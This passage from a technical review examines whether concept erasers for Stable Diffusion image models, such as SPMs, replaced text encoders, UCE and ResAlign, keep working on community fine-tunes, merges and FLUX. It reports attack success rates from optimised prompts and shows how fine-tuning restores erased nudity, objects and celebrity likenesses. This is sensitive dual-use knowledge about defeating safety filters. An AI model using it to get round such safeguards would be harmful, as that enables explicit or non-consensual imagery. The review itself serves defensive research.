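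Both papers cite Protogen v2.2, which makes up about 81% of the x3.4 merge, but they cite DreamShaper without giving a version number. The DreamShaper results may therefore not apply to DreamShaper 8, the version Lyu and colleagues used to show their cat SPM.

After transfer, AdvUnlearn's encoder worsened FID on all three models, particularly the community checkpoints, while S-GRACE's improved it on all three. S-GRACE improved FID even on v1.5, which already has the official encoder, so restoring something close to that encoder may not be why it helped DreamShaper and Protogen.

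Fuchi and Takagi saw a similar improvement, from 13.90 to 13.49, when they erased the Eiffel Tower from v1.5. For DreamShaper, closeness to real photographs is also a poor measure of whether replacing the text encoder has spoiled the illustrated look that some users want.

CLIP scores fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points when S-GRACE's encoder was moved to another model and by 1.6 to 2.2 points when AdvUnlearn's was, which suggests modest damage. For both methods, the drop was smaller on the community checkpoints than on v1.4.

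### Why DreamShaper might do worst

Neither paper establishes a cause, so the explanations here are conjecture. Given the same prompt, the replacement encoder produces the same vectors in DreamShaper as in Protogen, so any difference in the result must come from the U-Nets or the image decoders, though the decoders are unlikely to affect nudity.

The erased vectors probably still carry some trace of nudity, and DreamShaper's U-Net may respond to a weaker trace if it was trained on more nude images. Lykon's version notes do list explicit material among version 7's improvements. But without an eraser, optimised prompts succeeded slightly less often on DreamShaper than on v1.4 or v1.5, which doesn't suggest that DreamShaper draws nudity more readily. However, a rate above 90% leaves little room for an increase, and the prompts may have suited v1.4 better.

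Another possibility is that DreamShaper's U-Net responds differently to the altered vectors. Erasure training maps prompts for nudity to unusual text vectors, which may never have appeared in a U-Net's own training. AdvUnlearn's loss depends on how v1.4's U-Net responds to these vectors, so its encoder may come to rely on peculiarities of that U-Net. S-GRACE's erasing step doesn't involve a U-Net, which might explain why S-GRACE kept more of its effect on both community checkpoints. But it still uses v1.4's U-Net to find the inputs that it trains against, and the two methods differ in many other ways.

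Zhang and colleagues describe DreamShaper and Protogen, unlike v1.5, as dissimilar to v1.4. That may be why AdvUnlearn did worse on both, but it doesn't explain why its results differed between the two. Comparing the U-Nets' weights, as Farhadzadeh and colleagues did for Realistic Vision, could show whether DreamShaper has moved further from the base than Protogen.

A simpler experiment would be to run DreamShaper with the unerased v1.4 encoder. If DreamShaper's own encoder training makes nudity more likely, part of the reduction in the table would come from discarding that training rather than from the erasure. The same experiment would show how much of the change in image quality comes from losing Δ_T.

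### Evidence from sample images

For concepts other than nudity, the evidence on community checkpoints consists of example images. Fuchi and Takagi trained the text encoder of v1.5 on four real pictures of the concept they wanted to erase. They adjusted the encoder to make the U-Net predict the noise in these pictures less accurately, the reverse of ordinary training, and stopped after a few passes to limit the damage. The training took seven or eight seconds.

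They then put an encoder with Snoopy erased into v1.4 and one with the Eiffel Tower erased into DreamShaper. The erased subject was missing from the sample images for both models. They conclude that erasing a concept from an encoder guarantees its removal from any model that uses that encoder. The later nudity results contradict this as a general rule, because with S-GRACE's encoder, DreamShaper produced nudity about three and a half times as often as v1.4 did. Their own test also used only ordinary prompts.

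The Eiffel Tower test does not include a failure rate, which matters because example images and measured rates can disagree. Fuchi and Takagi show churches and parachutes as examples of failed erasure, yet on v1.5 a classifier recognised neither in the 100 images they generated for each. The classifier may have missed some, or the failures may depend on the prompt.

In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested a different kind of derivative. Their method, HiRM, changes only the text encoder's first block but trains it based on the last block's output. One version, HiRM-R, pushes that output towards random vectors when the prompt contains the concept. They combined the altered encoder with a v1.5 U-Net and a LoRA trained to make images more attractive. In the samples, dogs and frogs disappeared,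 while cats, rabbits and lakes remained.

An aesthetic LoRA is a fairly gentle test because there is no obvious reason it would strengthen the concepts of dogs or frogs. The comparison methods UCE and MACE, which edit the U-Net, suppressed the concept when combined with the same LoRA, although MACE's dog eraser also removed a cat. Adding these edits and the LoRA to the U-Net gives U + Δ_U + E, the same form as an adapter loaded onto a fine-tune. The samples therefore also provide some evidence that U-Net erasers transfer, at least to models with mild stylistic changes.

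### HiRM on FLUX

A replacement encoder can even work in a model that doesn't descend from Stable Diffusion. FLUX uses a CLIP text encoder too, so Lee and colleagues could put HiRM-R's encoder into FLUX Dev without any training.

They used three sets of optimised prompts from earlier work. Across the sets, these prompts produced nudity on FLUX in 87% to 88% of cases without an eraser, and in 38% to 44% with HiRM-R's encoder. On ordinary I2P prompts, the nudity rate fell less, from 4.49% to 3.23%. The CLIP score for everyday captions stayed at 0.308.

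On v1.4, HiRM-R reduced the rate on the same three sets to between 0% and 2%. Some loss of effectiveness on FLUX is unsurprising. FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged, so a description of nudity can still reach the image generator.

Transfer also depends on the method. Diff-QuickFix, which calculates a change to one matrix in the encoder's first block, almost matched HiRM-R on v1.4, with rates between 4% and 6% on the three sets, but on FLUX its rates were 52% to 64%. Lee and colleagues conclude that strong transfer is an advantage of HiRM and not a property of all erasers that edit the CLIP encoder.

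Their other results make the contrast less clear. On a fourth set of optimised prompts, HiRM-R lowered the rate on FLUX from 25.4% to 9.7%, while Diff-QuickFix lowered it to 12.2%. But Diff-QuickFix retained 76% of the effect it had on v1.4 with this set, slightly more than HiRM-R's 70%. Diff-QuickFix also transferred well to the aesthetic LoRA in the sample images. A good score on the base model is evidently not enough to predict how an encoder will do elsewhere, but how the encoders rank depends on the test.

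### What this means for adapters in the U-Net

Replacement encoders have worked on v1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen, but this is weak evidence that an SPM will transfer. It shows that these models' U-Nets still respond to erased text vectors in broadly the same way as v1.4's. An SPM's detectors and corrections also have to work on the new model.

The partial failure on DreamShaper is more worrying for an SPM, because it suggests that changes to the U-Net alone can undo much of an eraser's effect, and an SPM works inside the U-Net. But an SPM also acts on image features that a text encoder can't reach, so it might suppress nudity that arises there with little prompting. No one seems to have tested this by running the nudity SPM and a replacement encoder on DreamShaper with the same prompts.

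Such a comparison would also need scores on v1.4, because SPMs can be weak against optimised prompts even there. When Zhang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from v1.4, the attack success rate was 88% with an SPM and 2% with AdvUnlearn's encoder. For churches, it was 94% with the SPM and 6% with the encoder. The SPM did slightly less damage to image quality in both tests, with an FID of 16.65 against AdvUnlearn's 16.96 for Van Gogh and 16.76 against 18.06 for churches.

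An operator can use both kinds of eraser together, since they change different parts of the model. Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-R's encoder with an ESD eraser trained on FLUX itself. Across the three prompt sets, attack success rates were 33% to 41% with ESD alone and 4% to 13% with both. Combining a replacement encoder with an SPM in a v1 checkpoint could have side effects. The SPM was trained to detect vectors from the original encoder, so its detectors in the cross-attention layers might respond less to the replacement's vectors. If its prompt gate used the replacement encoder, the SPM's strength could change too.

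Adapters have a practical advantage when a platform wants to erase many concepts. It can load several SPMs together, although their combined effects are unpredictable. A model in the v1 family has only one text encoder, so every erasure has to be built into it. Fuchi and Takagi did this one concept at a time for tench (a fish), English springer spaniels and chainsaws. All three were nearly gone at the end, but a classifier's recognition rate for churches, which they had not erased, fell from 94% after the first erasure to 85% after the third.

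Lee and colleagues instead trained a separate LoRA on the encoder for each of six painting styles and averaged them. The averaged LoRA suppressed the six styles in 88% of images, but a classifier recognised the other styles only 66% of the time. Erasure worked better with a different eraser for each part of the model. With an encoder trained against nudity and a U-Net that SPEED had edited to remove 50 celebrities, a face recogniser found the erased celebrities in 3.6% of images, about the same as with SPEED alone. However, recognition of the celebrities that should have remained dropped from 88% to 79%.

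## Why transfer fails when a fine-tune strengthens the concept

Lyu and colleagues report one case in which a transferred SPM failed. Their prompt described a shirtless Arthur Pendragon flirting with his knight, both men in trousers. On unnamed community models, the nudity SPM did not clothe the characters at γ = 1 but did at γ = 2. They conclude that the SPM does not yet meet their expectations for a safe service.

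The community models may have needed a stronger eraser because they drew nudity more readily than v1.4, but Lyu and colleagues don't state which strength they used on v1.4 for this prompt. If γ = 1 was enough on v1.4, the community models did need a stronger eraser. The paper's appendix, however, gives γ = 2 as the general setting for nudity experiments. If v1.4 also had that setting, γ = 1 was only half the normal strength and might have failed on v1.4 too.

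The prompt gate adds to the uncertainty. The printed part of the prompt doesn't contain the word "nudity", so an active gate would have set the strength from text similarity alone, well below 1. The prompt also asks for a bare chest, so a model that follows prompts more closely would be more likely to show one despite the eraser, whether or not its maker had trained it on nudes.

### How much strengthening an eraser can absorb

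Recall that d is the change that the concept's name makes to the base model's prediction, and that an ideal eraser adds −(1 + η)d at γ = 1. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the concept's signal by k, so that the name now adds kd. With the eraser loaded, the derived checkpoint predicts what it would for the surrogate concept, plus a remainder of

(k − γ(1 + η))d

Some of the concept survives if the remainder is positive, and none does if it is zero or negative. The eraser therefore works as long as k is no larger than γ(1 + η).

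| Eraser settings | Largest k it can handle | Remainder at k = 1.5 | Remainder at k = 3 | Remainder at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, γ = 1 | 2 | −0.5d | d | 3d |
| η = 1, γ = 2 | 4 | −2.5d | −d | d |
| η = 3, γ = 1 | 4 | −2.5d | −d | d |
| η = 3, γ = 2 | 8 | −6.5d | −5d | −3d |

An ideal eraser with the usual settings (η = 1, γ = 1) can still cancel the concept's signal if a fine-tune doubles it. If the fine-tune triples the signal (k = 3), the eraser leaves a signal of d, which is as much as v1.4 produces without an eraser.

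This idealisation assumes that the concept still points in the same direction, that the surrogate's prediction hasn't changed, and that the eraser's correction stays the same size. The last assumption may be too pessimistic, because an SPM's correction is proportional to the signal its detectors receive. If fine-tuning also multiplied that signal by g, the remainder would be (k − γg(1 + η))d. With k = 3, g = 1.5 and the usual settings, the remainder is zero. But if the fine-tune strengthened the concept only in the layers' own weights, the detectors would receive the same signal as before, so g would be 1.

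In the reported failure, η was presumably 3, the setting for nudity. An ideal eraser would then fail at γ = 1 only if k were above 4. At a guidance scale of 7.5, that would be like running v1.4 with its guidance for nudity above 30. Guidance that high tends to produce garish, distorted pictures, so a popular checkpoint seems unlikely to have such a strong signal at ordinary settings.

A more plausible explanation is that the SPM applies only a fraction f of its intended correction, which leaves (k − fγ(1 + η))d. If f = 0.3, the eraser would barely succeed on v1.4, where k = 1, leaving −0.2d at γ = 1. On a checkpoint with k = 1.5, the same setting would leave 0.3d, which guidance amplifies to 2.25d. Raising γ to 2 would change the remainder to −0.9d. So a fine-tune that strengthened nudity by only 50% could produce the failure that Lyu and colleagues saw.

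The fraction f covers both what the SPM never learned on v1.4 and what it lost in transfer. There is good reason to suspect incomplete learning. The Snoopy SPM fell well short of its target on the base model, and *Erasing with Precision* (2025), which compares 11 erasure methods, found that common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" could be difficult to erase. On one of its measures, SPMs did well on characters and art styles but much worse on certain everyday objects. An eraser that barely suppresses a concept on the base model can't suppress a stronger version of it on a fine-tune.

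### When the concept gains a new direction

Fine-tuning can also teach a model forms of the concept that the base never drew. Someone might train a checkpoint on photographs of Snoopy plush toys, for example, and so add seams and fabric to the features that the model associates with his name. Let e be a direction perpendicular to d and of the same length, and let m be the size of the new component. The name "Snoopy" now adds kd + me, and the eraser leaves

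(k − γ(1 + η))d + me

No value of γ removes the second term. The table shows an example with k = 1, m = 0.8 and η = 1, where the total length combines both parts by Pythagoras's theorem.

| Strength γ | Part along d | Part along e | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.8 | 3.10 |

The eraser cancels the old Snoopy at γ = 0.5. Raising γ further pushes the picture away from the old Snoopy but leaves the plush toy's features at 0.8.

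Even a small change in the concept's direction can matter. If the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old one, the part outside d is 44% of the total length. In the few-step models that Ziv and Sharif studied, the similarity for "nudity" was 0.64 and 0.30, so the part outside d is 77% and 95% of the total length.

Their transferred erasers worked better than erasers trained on the few-step models, although by this geometry they should have done very badly. The geometric argument therefore overstates the problem, at least for those models. One possible reason is that distillation could have distorted the prediction in other ways, so not everything outside d is nudity. Another is that the image forms over several steps. If the eraser gets clothes onto a figure early on, the later steps have no bare skin to add detail to, even if the model has learned how. For the same reason,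 the success at γ = 2 in Lyu and colleagues' example doesn't rule out a new direction.

A tester could measure both effects before loading an eraser. The method would be to run the base and derived U-Nets on the same noisy images, with the concept's name and with the surrogate, and take the difference for each. If d̃ is the derived checkpoint's difference, then

k = (d̃ · d) / (d · d)

and d̃ − kd is the new component. A high k calls for a stronger eraser, while a large new component means that extra strength may not help.

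Comparing the two models' weights is not a good substitute. Farhadzadeh and colleagues compared v1.5 with Realistic Vision this way. They warn that a version of their similarity score weighted toward a layer's strongest directions may predict transfer poorly, because an adapter can amplify features that are very weak in the original weights. A fine-tune could likewise amplify a concept while barely affecting that score.

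### What community models emphasise

Researchers have mostly studied the purposes and outputs of community models, and their results don't measure k directly. The results do show that generating nudity and real people's likenesses are common purposes, so an eraser for either will often be used on a model that has strengthened that concept.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) made the most recent comparison of a base model with its own fine-tune, in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They had a language model rewrite news captions as sexually explicit prompts, gave these to five image generators with the external safety filters off, and asked people to rate the results. SDXL produced sexually explicit content in 32% of images and a community fine-tune of SDXL in 50%. A fine-tune of v1.5 reached 54%, but they did not test v1.5 itself. FLUX.1-dev, an official release,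 had the highest rate at 66%.

Each of these percentages comes from only 50 images. If SDXL and its fine-tune were equally likely to generate explicit images, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about 1 in 15 such comparisons.

The fine-tune may also follow prompts better in general. It scored higher than SDXL on ImageReward, which measures image quality and fit to the prompt, by 0.64 to 0.20 on ordinary news captions and 0.27 to −0.04 on explicit prompts. An eraser faces the same difficulty whether a fine-tune strengthens only nudity or every concept, because k is above 1 in both cases.

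Consistent with this, an older paper, *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), found that models from Civitai produced more harmful images than models from Hugging Face, a more general repository.

The largest survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), covers 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai. The share of images that the site classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That category seems to include everything above the mildest of five ratings, so it is much broader than nudity. The share also depends on what users asked for and chose to post, as well as on what the models tend to draw.

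Wagner and Cetinic's test of the checkpoints themselves was much smaller. They gave the prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten most downloaded checkpoints and to the base models v1.5 and SDXL, using the same random seed each time. Each model produced only one image per prompt, so the evidence is limited. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The base models also showed some of this bias, but less than the derived checkpoints.

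If the pattern is real, it reveals a problem that k doesn't capture. An SPM usually has the empty prompt as its surrogate, so k measures how much the word "nudity" adds to what the model draws by default. The word adds less in a checkpoint that already draws nudes by default, so k could be below 1 even though the checkpoint produces far more nudity than v1.4. The prompt "woman" also does little to activate a nudity eraser, because it neither contains the erased word nor resembles the prompts the SPM learned to suppress.

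Estimates of how many community models have a sexual purpose depend on the counting method. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) classed 3.7% of 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and Hugging Face as sexual, based on their names. Wagner and Cetinic looked at training captions instead, and found that among the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai, about half of those with readable captions had at least one tag from a category of sexual terms. The second figure is more relevant to erasers because it describes the training data that produced Δ. A model with a harmless name can still have learned a lot about nudity, though a single tag doesn't show how much.

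People who want nudity evidently build on base models that can already draw it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and found at least 179,345 for models based on Stable Diffusion 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data. Lyu and colleagues trained most of their erasers on the 1.x family, which can draw nudity.

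The other common purpose is generating likenesses of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads by December 2024. In their closer analysis, about 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of 4,358 FLUX variants were for generating an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Wagner and Cetinic found that 33,804 of Civitai's adapters (15.27%) were labeled as copying a real individual. Civitai has since banned such models, but people who downloaded them still have them, and about 5,000 of the models reportedly moved to Hugging Face.

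These models come close to a pure case of a new direction. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-generated nude images on 4chan, Stable Diffusion is not very good at depicting specific named people until someone fine-tunes it for them. Many of the people Hawkins and colleagues found in model names are not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For a woman that little known, v1.4 has no likeness to erase. An SPM trained on her name would learn to suppress whatever v1.4 generates for it, perhaps a generic woman, but nothing in its training would teach it to suppress the face that a later fine-tune adds.

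### Raising the strength

The simplest remedy is to raise γ, as Lyu and colleagues did in their failure case, but this also multiplies the eraser's side effects.

Lyu and colleagues didn't publish scores for a range of γ on any community model. The closest evidence comes from Snoopy SPMs that they trained with four values of η and tested on v1.4.

| η | CLIP error rate, Snoopy (%, higher = more erased) | FID, Mickey | FID, SpongeBob | FID, Pikachu | FID, dogs | FID, legislators |
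|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.13 | 27.06 | 30.44 | 18.90 | 9.76 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 30.75 | 18.61 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 31.75 | 28.90 | 32.41 | 21.40 | 11.65 | 8.66 |
| 10 | 41.38 | 29.80 | 33.75 | 22.29 | 12.57 | 10.08 |

Between the lowest and highest η, the error rate more than doubled, while the damage to SpongeBob rose by only 11%. The damage to legislators had the largest proportional increase, at 55%, but it started very low. FID against real photographs hardly changed (13.24 to 13.26).

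Raising η looks like a good trade-off. Raising γ would probably be a worse one, because the anchoring loss protects other concepts during training but not when an operator raises γ on a finished eraser. An operator who expects strengthened concepts might therefore do better to train the eraser once with a high η than to raise γ on a weaker one later. The same file could still be used for every checkpoint. This approach would have limits, though, since a twentyfold increase in η left most of the Snoopy images closer to Snoopy than to the surrogate.

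For artists' styles, Lyu and colleagues recommend γ = 2 and report that it doesn't harm other concepts. Assuming they used this setting in their own tests, the Van Gogh SPM altered pictures in the style of four other artists by an FID of 35 to 62, compared with 91 to 124 for ESD. The CLIP scores for those artists fell by no more than two points, so the pictures changed noticeably but still matched the artists' names. These tests used v1.4, and the extra strength might do more harm to other concepts on a fine-tune.

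A different kind of eraser shows the same trade-off. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes a method that fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more strongly, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights, giving W − αΔ_c. A modest α stopped the model from drawing the concept when the prompt named it, but an attack that searches for a new text vector could still recover it. A higher α resisted the attack better but risked damaging unrelated concepts.

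The task-vector formula suggests why applying a transferred eraser more strongly may not be enough. Subtracting enough of Δ_c would undo a community fine-tune's strengthening of the concept if the fine-tune had changed the weights in roughly the same way. But checkpoint makers usually train on different pictures for a different purpose, and the part of Δ that doesn't resemble Δ_c would remain.

### Training on the derived checkpoint

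An eraser trained on the derived checkpoint has the target −(1 + η)d̃, which includes both the stronger signal and any new direction. In principle this solves the whole problem, but Ziv and Sharif's results on few-step models suggest that the eraser may still learn its target poorly.

*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) offers a way to adapt to each checkpoint without training. Its method, AdaVD, works on the value vectors, which carry information from the prompt into the image through the cross-attention layers. In essence, it replaces a value vector v with

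v − (v · u)u

where u is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the erased concept. This removes the whole component along u, however large it is, so a higher k makes no difference. The model in use also supplies u, so AdaVD can follow a concept whose direction has changed. The paper shows Snoopy and Van Gogh disappearing from DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, separately and together. These are sample images without failure rates, and AdaVD can't catch a concept that reaches the picture by some route other than the cross-attention layers.

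Retraining SPMs for each model would give up much of their advantage. Lyu and colleagues calculate that SPMs take 24.5 GPU-hours to erase 20 concepts from five models, including time to generate 60 images per model, because they train each SPM only once. Training every SPM afresh on all five models would take 120.5 hours, compared with 70.25 for ESD and 40.25 for Concept Ablation on the same assumptions. A platform could limit the extra training time by retraining only for the checkpoints that differ most from the base, and CivitAI has a separate configuration for models based on Pony.

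ProLoRA, the method by Farhadzadeh and colleagues that projects a LoRA onto another model's layers, would take less compute because it needs no training. It transferred an origami style well from SDXL to a four-step version of SDXL, and less well to the four-step version of SSD-1B. ProLoRA can correct for layers whose directions have rotated. But it uses only the two models' weights and the adapter, so it can't detect that the new model generates Snoopy more strongly or as a plush toy.

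Adding a replacement text encoder, as Lee and colleagues did with ESD on FLUX, might also help by weakening the signal before it reaches the U-Net. This would reduce both k and m for prompts that name the concept. It could still fail on a strengthened concept, since S-GRACE's encoder on its own let 44% of optimised prompts through on DreamShaper.

### Training one eraser on several checkpoints

A platform could also train a single eraser on several checkpoints at once, by averaging the SPM's usual loss over n of them:

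(1/n) Σⱼ [L_era(Wⱼ) + λL_anc(Wⱼ)]

Here Wⱼ is the weights of checkpoint j, and the targets are that checkpoint's own predictions. The anchoring loss would then preserve other concepts as each checkpoint renders them, which training on v1.4 alone can't do. Each pass through all the checkpoints would take about n times as much compute as a step on one, but the result would still be one file.

The idealised model gives some idea of what to expect if the eraser can make only one fixed correction for the concept. The best compromise is then the average of the corrections that the training checkpoints need. With η = 1, checkpoints with k = 1 and k = 3 need −2d and −6d, so the eraser learns −4d. This leaves remainders of −3d and −d, so the concept is removed from both. On a checkpoint outside the training set with k = 5, the same correction would leave a remainder of d, so the concept would still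 be present.

Averaging over checkpoints works less well for new directions. Suppose each of n checkpoints has learned its own extra form of the concept, with m = 0.8 and no overlap between them. The shared eraser then removes only 1.6/n of each form, which is all 0.8 with two checkpoints but leaves 0.64 with ten. Training on several checkpoints should therefore help most when they have learned the same things, for instance because they are merges with common ancestors.

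A real SPM is more flexible than this because its detectors can respond differently to different checkpoints' signals, but it still has only one correction vector per layer. Extra vectors made almost no difference when Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey from v1.4. That test covered only one character on one model, though, and extra vectors might help more when an eraser has to handle several versions of a concept.

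## Erasers built in before fine-tuning or merging

In the cases so far, an operator loaded the eraser after someone had fine-tuned or merged the model. A developer can instead erase a concept from the base checkpoint and publish the edited weights, which other people then fine-tune or merge. Built-in erasers such as ESD would normally reach users this way.

On paper, the two orders look alike. Loading an eraser last at γ = 1 gives W + Δ + E, and building it in first gives W + E + Δ′. The difference lies in how Δ′ comes about. Its training starts from W + E and can change the weights in any way that lowers the training loss, which may include undoing part of the eraser. If it undoes a fraction ρ and otherwise resembles ordinary fine-tuning, the result is

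W + Δ + (1 − ρ)E

When an eraser works after being loaded into a fine-tuned or merged model, its correction evidently still fits that model. But nobody has trained the model since, so ρ is zero, and the result can't be used to estimate how large ρ would be if the eraser were built in first. Conversely, an eraser that fine-tuning destroys might work well if an operator loaded it after fine-tuning.

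### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran the broadest test of built-in erasers. They applied seven erasure methods to v1.4 and then fine-tuned each edited model on pictures that didn't show the erased concept:

- After erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities.
- After erasing Iron Man, they trained on other characters, such as Gandalf and SpongeBob.
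- After erasing cars, ships and birds, they trained on subjects such as trout, roses and lobsters.
- After erasing hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, they trained on I2P prompts whose images a classifier had never flagged.

Training lasted 1,000 steps and updated a LoRA for most methods and all the weights for UCE. The table shows how often, in percent, automatic judges detected the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

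| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
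| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

ESD lost almost all its effect on celebrities and objects, while UCE barely changed. The test prompts for unsafe content had produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, and UCE had hardly lowered that rate in the first place, so its stability on unsafe content means little.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE holds up because it edits only the cross-attention layers, using an exact formula that maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a person". The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation, because when they fine-tuned only those layers, the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4% of images.

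Less training can also bring a concept back. After MACE erased ten celebrities, LoRA fine-tuning on 50 pictures for 1,000 steps led to 16% resurgence, and fine-tuning on 250 pictures for only 20 steps led to 12%. Erased objects also appeared in pictures whose prompts didn't mention them, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane, but in fewer than 1% of prompts for every method.

These fine-tuning sets were harmless but not entirely unrelated. The celebrity pictures had captions such as "A portrait of [name]", the same wording as a test prompt, so the model may have relearned to produce a recognisable face for this phrase. Training pictures generated by v1.4 could also pull an edited model back towards v1.4.

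### Why harmless training undoes an eraser

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified linear model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy input by a matrix. Training adds noise in all directions. If erasure has set the model's output to zero in every direction belonging to the concept, the model makes errors in those directions, and training pushes it to reduce those errors. In their derivation, this push has size √(1 − a), where a runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture.

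They conclude that any overlap between the concept and the directions that fine-tuning changes will bring some of the concept back. However, their formula uses the worst-case overlap, so it guarantees no return if even one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to the concept. The proof therefore supports a weaker claim than the one they make, and it applies only to linear models.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They trained an ESD nudity eraser as a LoRA, left it in place, and trained a second LoRA on Pokémon pictures. The share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%, and the share with nudity from 0.7% to 5.8%. Nudity returned early in training, before the generated images had taken on the Pokémon style.

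They then subtracted the second LoRA from the original v1.4, giving W − Δ′. In their sample images, this model produced less nudity, even with prompts for nudity. So Δ′ seems to promote nudity, although the Pokémon pictures contained none. This is consistent with Δ′ including −ρE.

The type of training mattered. When Kim and colleagues changed all the weights for both erasing and fine-tuning, the share of unsafe images rose only from 9.2% to 13.6%. When they erased by changing all the weights but fine-tuned with a LoRA, the share fell slightly, to 8.9%.

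LoRA training on Pokémon pictures did not increase nudity in plain v1.4, which has no eraser. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), NudeNet flagged 36.0% of the model's images for sexual prompts from I2P before the training and 32.7% after. This counts against another possible explanation, that Pokémon training makes any model draw more nudity, with or without an eraser.

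### DreamBooth on an erased model

DreamBooth can be a much harder test, because its user may train on pictures of the erased concept itself. For *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang erased ten kinds of object from v1.4, including churches, chainsaws and parachutes, and then ran DreamBooth on pictures of them. An image classifier gave these average recognition rates:

| Eraser | Plain v1.4 (%) | After erasing (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
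|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 |

UCE's erasure was very stable under harmless fine-tuning but failed here. Results for individual objects varied widely around the average, though. With UCE, recognition of chainsaws rose from 0% to 98.5%, while recognition of golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15.0%.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased concepts had remained dormant in the model. But DreamBooth is designed to teach a model subjects it can't draw, so the model may have learned the objects afresh. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the training on a model that had never been trained on the objects.

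They also erased five artists' styles. With ESD, the average CLIP similarity to the style's description rose from 0.093 to 0.666 after DreamBooth, but the original v1.4 had scored only 0.219. Because the final score is three times the original model's, it can't measure only how much of the style came back, so the object results are more reliable.

Li, Gu and colleagues applied their nudity eraser, ResAlign, to a model and then fine-tuned it on dog photographs with DreamBooth. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet flagged 0.2% of the fine-tuned model's images, compared with 36.5% for plain v1.4 trained in the same way. The dog's likeness was only slightly worse, with a DINO score of 0.861 against 0.876.

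### Erasers designed to survive fine-tuning

ResAlign prepares for later fine-tuning by simulating it during erasure. If V stands for the weights during erasure and V_FT for the same weights after a simulated fine-tune, training minimises

L_harm(V) + a·R(V) + b·[L_harm(V_FT) − L_harm(V)]

L_harm is low when the model is bad at reproducing harmful pictures, and R penalises changes to its predictions for harmless prompts. The last term penalises any harmful ability that the simulated fine-tuning restores, and a and b set the balance between the terms. The simulations vary the pictures, the number of steps, the learning rate and the training method.

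Li, Gu and colleagues compared ResAlign with other erasers by fine-tuning every weight for 200 steps on harmless subsets of the DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB datasets. The table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged. The figure in brackets is the share of the eraser's original reduction that remained, taking 36.0% as the rate without an eraser.

| Eraser | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
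|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 (66%) | 22.1 (48%) |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 (19%) | 33.4 (11%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 (75%) | 29.8 (18%) |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 (95%) | 6.9 (81%) |

Training on DiffusionDB did more damage to every eraser. The dataset consists of images that people generated with Stable Diffusion, so training on it may pull an edited model back towards the original.

Most of ResAlign's resilience comes from varying the simulations. Without the last term, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Adding the term with one fixed simulation lowered it only to 18.3%. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and also varying the training settings lowered it to 1.9%.

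These are strong results for light fine-tuning. The longest run was 500 steps, far short of the training behind many community checkpoints, and the tests mostly cover sexual content. When Li, Gu and colleagues mixed explicit images into the fine-tuning data, ResAlign weakened too, though less than the other erasers. They think perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, since a model can always learn the erased content as if it were new.

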